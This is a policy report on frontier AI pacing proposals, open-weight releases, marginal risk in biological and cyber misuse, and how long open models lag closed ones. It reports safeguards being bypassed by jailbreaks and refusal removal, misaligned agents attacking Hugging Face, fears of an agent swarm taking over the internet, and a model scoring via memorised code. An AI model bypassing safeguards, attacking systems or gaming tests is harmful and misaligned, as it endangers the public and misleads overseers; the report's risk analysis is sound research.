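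The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which thezvi considers essential to its success, and it did not mention open weights. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified capability level in a given jurisdiction. It suggests that domestic rules could come before an international agreement.

Because the request was modest, people with very different views could sign it, and by 2 August 1,324 had done so, according to Willison. In an early tally reproduced by thezvi, the signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but these figures do not show that most employees agree. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios, so it was not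 purely an employee revolt.

### Amodei's essays of September and November

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and said that companies had to slow down now. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what misaligned agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

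He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models show both how to build AI well and what can go wrong, so he believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as some banks do with government supervisors.
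2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that they would apply only to frontier companies, and that he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Neither Diario TI's summary of the principles nor the one in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) includes a separate rule for open weights, and September's three steps do not include one either. The table adds what each principle would probably mean for a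 frontier company that publishes its models.

| Principle | What the law would require | Consequence for an open developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks when starting to train a frontier model, when using it internally and when releasing it; report serious incidents | It can assess the model but may never hear of incidents involving copies |
| Testing and auditing | Submit to government or licensed testers; officials may block training, internal use or release | Officials can block publication but cannot undo it |
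| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access similar to an employee's | Much the same as for a closed developer |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor | Others could use the published weights immediately |
| Pacing | Meet safety standards that rise with capability, or stop training or deployment | It needs safeguards that still work after users alter the model |

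The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. In the full form of this process, a model would build its successor without human involvement. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helped to build the next one. According to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. Safety research would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

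This principle works poorly for open release. A closed developer can keep a new model away from its own capabilities researchers and forbid customers from using it to build rival models. If an open developer published the same model on the first day, every other laboratory could use it immediately. A law would also have to delay publication, or somehow bind everyone who downloaded the weights.

Anthropic has started to apply weaker versions of these rules to itself. It is trying a 14-day wait and has delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mynavi News reports that smaller research projects are continuing and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security and alignment work is not good enough by January. Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff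 into safety work, with more than 100 to follow. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse.

### OpenAI and the state legislators

A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and Greg Brockman used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose a different kind of limit, one on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand what it was doing. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one.

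OpenAI suggests setting the limits by combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores, but outsiders cannot check them because they come from the company's internal code. Open weights would help because anyone can run a published model on a chosen text and measure its perplexity directly. InfoCom's account mentions no special rule for open weights, and OpenAI does not specify who would enforce the limits.

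Five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California had already called on all frontier laboratories to immediately establish a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify. They made the call in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, published on 3 September (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

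Their statement does not mention open weights, though an open developer at the frontier would presumably have to join. It also leaves the companies with a legal problem, because an agreement among competitors to delay better products may violate antitrust law, even if its purpose is safety. This is one reason Amodei wants government support for the second step of his September plan.

### Whether slower leaders would help open developers

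Amodei claimed that pacing would hold back only the leaders, and he wrote in his August post on X that it would help challengers, "including open-weights".

The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose an open developer is six months behind, and the leader loses 75 days on each new generation while the open developer loses none. If nothing else changed, the open developer would catch up after two or three generations. In reality it would gain less, because the leader could keep working with its older models during the wait. A developer that relied on distillation would also have fewer new models to copy.

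The rest of Amodei's programme reduces the benefit further. Many of the challengers closest to the frontier are Chinese, and he wants to deny them chips and stop them distilling American models. American and European open developers would gain more, but pacing would only help them train better models, not release them. Whether a model can help with a biological attack depends on its own abilities, not on how far ahead the leaders are. An open developer could catch up freely until its model became dangerous enough to require a test, and might then be unable to publish it.

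Critics also doubt that the costs would fall mainly on the leading AI companies. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, argues that Anthropic can afford testers, evaluators and a waiting period much more easily than a company trying to reach the frontier. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, told his followers that such rules would let incumbents write the regulations and shut out everyone behind them. Exemptions for small companies partly answer this objection, but only for companies below the "regulatory cliff" that Ben Brooks describes.

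Amodei responds to doubts about his motives by pointing to choices that have cost Anthropic money. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, these include delaying Mythos, supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these decisions were expensive but thinks circumstances forced some of them.

Anthropic's requests to Congress are better evidence than its motives, and they have been less ambitious than Amodei's essays. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October, would have let a judge halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the pacing ideas were so new that the company was still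 working out whether they could become law. thezvi objects in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that an opening offer to Congress shows what a company will settle for.

### Checking a company's own delay

The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original plan to start training in November, and that outsiders might not see when training begins. It still considers the delay real. Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But the disclosure reveals little about what the company did with the time. The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt as safety research.

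Amodei agrees that nobody should rely entirely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and his solution is embedded evaluators. With real access, evaluators could check training schedules and see which teams were using a new model. In a separate post on the November essay, thezvi welcomes the idea but says that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that audits will constrain a company that wants to follow the wording of a rule but ignore its purpose.

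Developers who release open models need evaluators too. Outsiders can examine a finished model once its weights are published, but they can't tell from the weights when the developer started training it or whether the developer had been using it privately for months.

### Why halt advocates want more

Many supporters of a halt consider all this far too weak. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that "Pacing the Frontier" understated the danger. He wrote that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar's response to the November essay: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently.

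These critics can cite Amodei's own figures. In September he hoped for an extra year or two, but a wait of 60 to 90 days for each new model would take four to six generations to add up to one year, and it would restrict only one use of each model. His fifth principle could slow development much more, since it would stop companies from training models whose safeguards lagged behind their abilities. The effect would depend on the thresholds, and Diario TI notes that he proposes no specific values.

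Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, AI's benefits would be great, and he believes people can build it safely. The first reason applies mainly to a halt that leaves China out, and thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would recognise this in time.

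## How much danger a release adds

A high score on the tests Amodei proposes would not show how much danger a release would add. A model that can explain how a nerve agent works adds little danger if a library book explains it equally well, or if people can already download another model that does. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible.

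### The method, in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the usual way of assessing marginal risk, adapted from computer security, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Most of them were academics, but some worked for Meta, Hugging Face or GitHub, which all have an interest in open release.

The analyst first describes one specific threat, including who the attacker is and what resources he has, because a lone hacker and an intelligence service would use a model differently. He then sets out the risk that exists without open models and the defences people already have against it. After that, he looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse than the internet, older software or closed models already do. He then judges how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps with the same models. Finally, he lists the assumptions that would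 change the answer if they were wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through one cyber threat, the automated search for software flaws. They dealt with biology only briefly, so in the last column of the table this report applies their steps to a person without laboratory training who wants to make a dangerous virus.

| Step | Finding software flaws to attack | A novice trying to make a virus |
|---|---|---|
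| Threat | Hackers, criminal groups or states use a model to find a way into other people's systems | One person, with little money and no training, uses a model as a tutor |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automatic tools, such as programs that feed software random inputs until it fails | Scientific papers and websites already contain much of the information |
| Existing defences | Layers of security, scans of a company's own code, rewards for people who report flaws | Checks by DNA suppliers, and the difficulty of laboratory work |
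| Evidence that open models add risk | None from real attacks in 2024; strong test results in 2026 | Little advantage over the internet in early studies; no good trial of 2026 models |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can run the same models on their own code and issue patches | Supplier checks can improve quickly, but vaccines take much longer |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools than attackers, and use them | Practical skill holds novices back more than lack of information |

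In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models in cybersecurity to be low. They knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model to automate the search for software flaws. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because an AI company monitoring its customers cannot easily tell a criminal looking for flaws from a programmer looking for flaws to fix.

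The method does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to fake sexual images of real people and found a considerable marginal risk. Open image models let people with no skill make these images of a particular person, and many of the models run on an ordinary laptop or phone. Victims had already come to harm.

They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. An incomplete study may be right that a danger exists, but it does not show that open release increases it. Some newer work has the same gap. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard took a week in 2026 to break down the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, after which the model produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. This showed that the safeguards were weak, but to show that the release had made anyone more dangerous,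 Mindgard would also have needed to compare those answers with what the same person could get from a search engine or an older model.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also leave out loss of human control over AI, which is what most advocates of a halt fear. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework for open-weight models too, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes loss of control more likely than selling access does. The evidence on marginal risk therefore concerns people who misuse models, so even if it were all reassuring, it would not answer the case for a halt.

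### How small increases add up

The main difficulty with marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose that ten developers each publish a model, and that each release adds 5 per cent to the risk left by the last. If the risk starts at 100, the first release raises it to 105 and the second to 110.25. After the tenth, it is 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163, although each developer can truthfully say that its own model added only 5 per cent.

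Published weights stay in circulation, which makes this worse. When a company withdraws a closed model, the next developer has to compare its own model with whatever remains, but each open release permanently raises the baseline for judging the next one. Two open developers can each cite the other's latest release to justify their next.

A regulator could avoid this by comparing every release with the level of risk at a fixed date. Suppose it allowed a total rise of 20 per cent. The first three releases would raise the risk by about 16 per cent, and the fourth would take it past the limit. The regulator would have to refuse the fourth developer, even though its model raised the risk by no larger a percentage than each of the first three had. That is hard on the fourth developer, but a regulator that compared each release only with the one before would never refuse anyone.

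Measuring risk from a fixed date also attributes to open developers some changes they did not cause. Closed models improve as well, and attackers sometimes get past their filters, so part of the increase would have happened anyway. Defences change too. If defenders cut the risk by 5 per cent after every release, ten releases would leave it slightly below where it began. The calculation therefore shows that "our model adds little" is a weak argument unless the developer states the baseline, but it does not prove that a series of releases is dangerous.

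### Evidence on biological weapons

OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it published GPT-OSS in August 2025 (Wallace et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Its researchers assumed that somebody would retrain the model for harm, so they did this themselves. They trained one version to be as good as possible at biological tasks with the help of web browsing, and another to solve hacking challenges. This was a better test than questioning the original model, because a serious attacker would modify it first.

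The retrained models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. GPT-OSS might have let people do slightly more in biology than other open models did, but Wallace and colleagues did not think it advanced the frontier substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish GPT-OSS.

Some of the gaps were small. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger GPT-OSS model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. The best models on that test, some of them open, came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. The release of GPT-OSS seemed to add little because DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which people could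 also download, scored about as well. If those two companies had kept their weights private, releasing GPT-OSS would have added much more to what was publicly available, even with the same score.

OpenAI was also judging a model that it wanted to release, and it measured answers on a computer rather than work in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues measured laboratory work in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 novices tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic material. They randomly assigned each novice access to either the internet alone or both the internet and language models.

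Only 5.2 per cent of people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. With about 77 people in each group, that is four successes against five, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. The group with models did better on four of the five separate tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have been anything from a moderate handicap to a very large benefit.

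The trial is good evidence that models that score close to experts on written questions did not turn novices into competent virologists in the summer of 2025. A novice may not know which question to ask, and written answers do not give a person manual skill. But the trial compared language models with the internet, not open models with closed ones. It also did not show how much models help a trained biologist, who needs help with only one or two steps, or a state laboratory.

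Models have improved a great deal since then, and the evidence on the newer ones is thinner. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4.6 is closed, so Anthropic can at least watch for such use. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison. These findings don't show that anyone has come closer to making a weapon, but they describe models unlike those in the 2025 trial.

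### Evidence on cyberattacks

Researchers can test hacking much more directly than biology, because they can build a real network and let the model attack it. The most careful comparison of open and closed models is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and allowed five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a person with some technical background could solve to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also an open model, matched the older Claude Opus 4.5.

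The models then attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack took 32 steps, which AISI estimated a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had never been at the frontier for hacking. Overall, AISI put the best open models four to seven months behind the closed ones.

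Safeguards hardly hindered the testing. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and AISI asked again. The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

These networks had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results overstate what the models could do against a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. For marginal risk, the important result is that GLM-5.2 could do little that the best closed models could not already do, although it let attackers do it in private.

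The next large step came in August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared only with selected defenders in April. On a set of flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The difference could easily be due to chance. In another test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

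Anthropic also had researchers work alongside the model. In one session it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them so that a malicious web page could read files on a visitor's computer. In tests, simple tricks got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models with their protections on. After the researchers altered the model's weights to weaken its refusals, it could still do most of its normal work.

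Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has long warned about this danger, so its report needs outside confirmation, and there is some. Fasano and colleagues cite an assessment that CAISI had published twelve days earlier. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that American officials considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks, though about four months behind the leading American systems.

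The security company Irregular then ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine out of ten attacks in a similar but not identical test.

Memorised code may also inflate such scores. In a separate exercise, Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular reviewed. Memorised code can reveal what has been changed in a program, but it would not help an attacker find a flaw that had been there from the beginning. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so their scores may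 be inflated too.

Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic said had been matched, dates from April. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint American and British evaluation in July, in which the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, carried out the most severe kind of attack on an average of 20 out of 41 Chrome flaws. Kimi K3 did so on none. The July and September tests may have used different settings, so their numbers are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that GLM-5.3 was well behind the frontier and well ahead of every earlier open model. CAISI had found that K3 itself was better at hacking than GLM-5.2. Three releases in about three months had therefore each raised the level of open models' hacking ability, the last by much more than 5 per cent.

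Z.ai did not immediately respond when The Straits Times asked about Irregular's findings. The company had postponed the release by about two weeks for security checks and stronger safeguards, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, but Anthropic's tests suggest the extra work achieved little. Z.ai helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which argues that the cost of running the largest models limits their misuse to attackers with plenty of money and skill.

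That argument has weakened. Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome. The model combined them into a working attack after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. Renting the model from Z.ai cost $20.40, and Z.ai could in principle have noticed what it was being used for. An attacker who wanted privacy would have to pay for their own hardware, but a small model needs much less of it.

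These test results make the 2024 judgment that open models added little to the danger of cyberattacks out of date, at least on capability. They don't show how much more damage attackers have done, because every test took place in a sealed environment.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In cybersecurity, those who signed Nvidia's July letter saw the added capability as a reason to publish models, because they thought defenders needed models as strong as the attackers'. In his reply, which Anthropic published, Amodei doubted that defenders would gain more than attackers.

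Hugging Face's experience in July supports the signatories. When its staff tried to analyze the code that OpenAI's agents had used against it, Claude's safeguards blocked them, and they had to use GLM-5.2 instead. The safeguards hindered the victim without preventing the attack, which had come from another company's models.

The case shows that defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse them. That model may not need to be as strong as the attacker's, since GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being weaker than the best closed models. A closed developer could meet the same need by switching off the filters for customers it has checked. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos Preview, and the defenders it selected found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But a company can rely on such a scheme only if the developer approved it before the emergency, and a small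 firm or a hospital abroad may never get the approval, which it would not need to use an open-weight model.

The same freedom helps attackers, and one investigation cannot show which side gains more. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. Both skills are useful to defenders, but discovering vulnerabilities is just as useful to attackers.

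An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. Zhang adds that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust them with the most important systems, whereas an attacker whose tool fails can try again. He cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking that attackers would benefit more, at least in the short term. But defenders also have advantages. They own the systems, so they can see all the code and monitor all the traffic, and they can search a program for flaws before they sell it.

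Above all, defenders can repair software quickly. When a browser company fixes a flaw, most of its users get an automatic update within days, and a company that runs its software on its own servers can protect every customer at once. Suppose a model can find 100 flaws in a program. If defenders have the model for three months before it becomes public, they may fix 90, leaving only ten for attackers to find. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers can start with all 100. Defenders therefore gain more from having a strong model first than from having one as good as the attackers'. This supports delaying the release of a model that is very good at hacking, but not withholding it forever, because the delay becomes less valuable as the flaws are fixed.

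Many systems do not update so quickly. Anthropic's researchers found exploitable flaws in drivers for wireless and graphics chips and in the software of network-connected devices, which owners often leave unrepaired for years. Announcing a repair can even help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. If a model can turn that announcement into a working attack in eight hours, a company that installs updates once a week may be exposed for more than six days. Powerful open models shorten the time defenders have to respond, even when defenders use the same models to find the flaws.

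In biology, repair is much slower. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise the first vaccine until December, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Better AI could hardly have shortened the design. Most of the time went on trials, manufacturing and distribution, which a defender with an excellent model would still have to do.

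Amodei is describing what future models might do, and no test has shown that a model available today can do it. Attackers also have to do physical work, which nearly all of the novices in the 2025 trial found difficult. Some defences can be ready before an attack, too. If DNA suppliers refuse a dangerous order, nobody needs a vaccine, and an attacker cannot get around that refusal by downloading a better model. But the defenders' physical task is much larger than the attacker's, because an attacker who succeeds once, in one laboratory, leaves them with whole populations to protect.

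The July letter's argument about defenders is explicitly about cybersecurity and does not carry over to biology. An open model that finds software flaws may do harm for a time and then leave the world's software more secure. But defenders would gain little from a model that could guide someone through making a pandemic virus, since they would mostly be waiting for factories and clinical trials. A general-purpose model may have both abilities, and publishing it releases both unless the developer can remove or separate the dangerous knowledge in a way that lasts.

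### What researchers would need to measure

Another laboratory trial, with current models, would do most to settle the biological question. It would need at least three groups: one given only the internet, one given the best open model from a fixed earlier date, and one given the newest open model with its refusals removed. Comparing the last two would measure what the new release added. A fourth group, given a closed model with its safeguards on, would show how much keeping the weights private helps. The trial should include trained biologists as well as novices, because a model may be most helpful to people who already know almost enough.

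The trial would also have to be much larger. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6 per cent of the group without models completed the work. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as that trial had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate by the usual statistical standard. They would need about 700 per group to detect a rise of 63 per cent, and about 90,000 to detect a rise of 5 per cent.

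No one will run a trial on 90,000 people, so researchers could observe the total in the earlier calculation but never the individual steps. This is a practical reason to compare new models with a baseline from a fixed earlier date, because a developer that compares its model only with the previous one will nearly always find no measurable difference, whether or not the danger is growing.

In cybersecurity, researchers could make the existing tests more realistic by adding staff who respond to alarms and by using private code that no model can have memorised. They would also need two measurements from outside the laboratory. The first compares the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first working attack with the time ordinary organisations take to install the patch. If attacks are getting faster and patching is not, open models are probably helping attackers more than defenders.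 The second is the number of flaws that defenders have found and fixed with open models and could not have fixed with closed ones. Hugging Face's investigation is one example, but one example is not enough to judge the July letter's claim.

Investigators could also record which models attackers used in real incidents. But these records would miss many of the cases that matter most, because nobody else sees what a criminal asks a model running on his own computer.

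Researchers should also say in advance what kind of attacker they have in mind. Zhang proposes describing the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and available time. Otherwise a developer can cite a trial with novices to show that its model is safe while a critic cites a test with experts to show that it is dangerous, and both can be right because the results apply to different people. Even a large trial that found no effect would only set an upper limit on how much the model helped people like those who took part.

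Developers could pay for most of this work before a release, because only the testers would need the weights. The only part that must be done after the release is counting real attacks.

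## Whether a halt could hold while weights are public

If the leading closed developers stopped training more capable models and open developers carried on, the halt would limit AI's abilities only until the open models caught up. The time this took would depend partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Most estimates of that lag for 2026 fall between three and ten months.

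### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day, it took the open model with the highest score and found the last date on which that model would have matched the best closed model. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch re-estimated them many times and counted the open model as a match if it scored higher at least 5 per cent of the time. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

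Over the same period, open models trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points. That frontier rose from 150 points in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to about 159 in April 2026, or about 13 points a year. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, so the stricter estimate better reflects the gap.

Mozilla used a different kind of measurement to estimate that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results for open and closed models. For closed models, the task length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

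The lag also varies with the task. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, sets score thresholds on 17 benchmarks and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each threshold. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The most likely reason is that open developers tune their models more closely to public tests. But testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep private questions secret, and a host that runs a model badly makes the lag look longer.

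AISI found that open models lag by four months on short cybersecurity tasks and by nearly seven on long simulated attacks. It had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for the open models of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that involves judging photographs of half-assembled furniture. On some other tasks, open models do not lag. Kimi K3 entered a public ranking for building web pages in first place, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

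Researchers also disagree about the trend. The LessWrong analysis found that the lag had grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the lag moves in cycles, in which a closed developer pulls ahead with a breakthrough and others then work out how it was done. They measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each cycle, and found that the time had roughly halved with each one. It was eight and a half months for reasoning models and about five or six for the latest cycle, agents that carry out long tasks. Both findings can be true, because matching the first model of a cycle is easier than matching the newest.

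Extrapolating such trends has not worked well. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) drew a line through past lags that reached zero on that date. When the day came, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

These figures give the age of the closed models that open ones have just matched, but whether a halt could hold depends on how long open developers would take to reach the best closed model of the day. The lag can be short even when the gap in ability is large, if the best closed model has just improved sharply. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.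 By late 2026, on a revised version of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### How long a one-sided halt would last

If open models trail by g index points on the day closed developers stop, and open developers gain r points a year, the open models catch up after g / r years. Mozilla found a gap of 5 ECI points on 1 September 2026. Closing that gap would take four months if open developers gain 15 points a year, and eight months at half that speed.

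Fifteen points a year is slightly high. In Epoch's data, the best open score rose from 133.1 with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 151.6 with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, which is 14 points a year. Counting only from DeepSeek's updated R1 in May 2025, the rate is between 10 and 11 points a year.

The gap may also be larger than it looks, because closed developers finish training their models well before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable. At the closed frontier's recent pace, that delay adds about 4 points to the gap. The table shows how long open developers would need to catch up under different assumptions.

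| Gap on the day of the halt | Open models gain 15 points a year | 10 points a year | 7.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points (Mozilla, September 2026) | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 8 points (Epoch AI's average, early 2026) | 6 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 12 points (the same, plus unreleased models) | 10 months | 14 months | 19 months |

Amodei hoped that slowing down would give researchers an extra year or two to work on alignment. If closed developers alone stopped, researchers would get a full year in three of these nine cases and two years in none. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 was short enough to fit into most of them.

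### What would change the speed of open developers

The calculation treats r as fixed, but a halt would change how fast open developers improve. They can now distil stronger models, copy methods, and learn from others' results that something can be done, all of which depend on somebody being ahead of them.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is probably the most valuable way for a developer with less computing power to keep up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Distillation might let a developer reach similar abilities with several times less computing power, which would narrow that gap without closing it, though the evidence is patchy.

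A halt on training would leave the existing closed models running, so open developers could go on distilling them. Open models might approach the closed models' level almost as fast as before, but their developers would then have no stronger models to distil. Going further would take their own discoveries and a lot of trial and error. So r would probably fall as the gap narrowed, and open models might stay level with the closed ones for some time before passing them.

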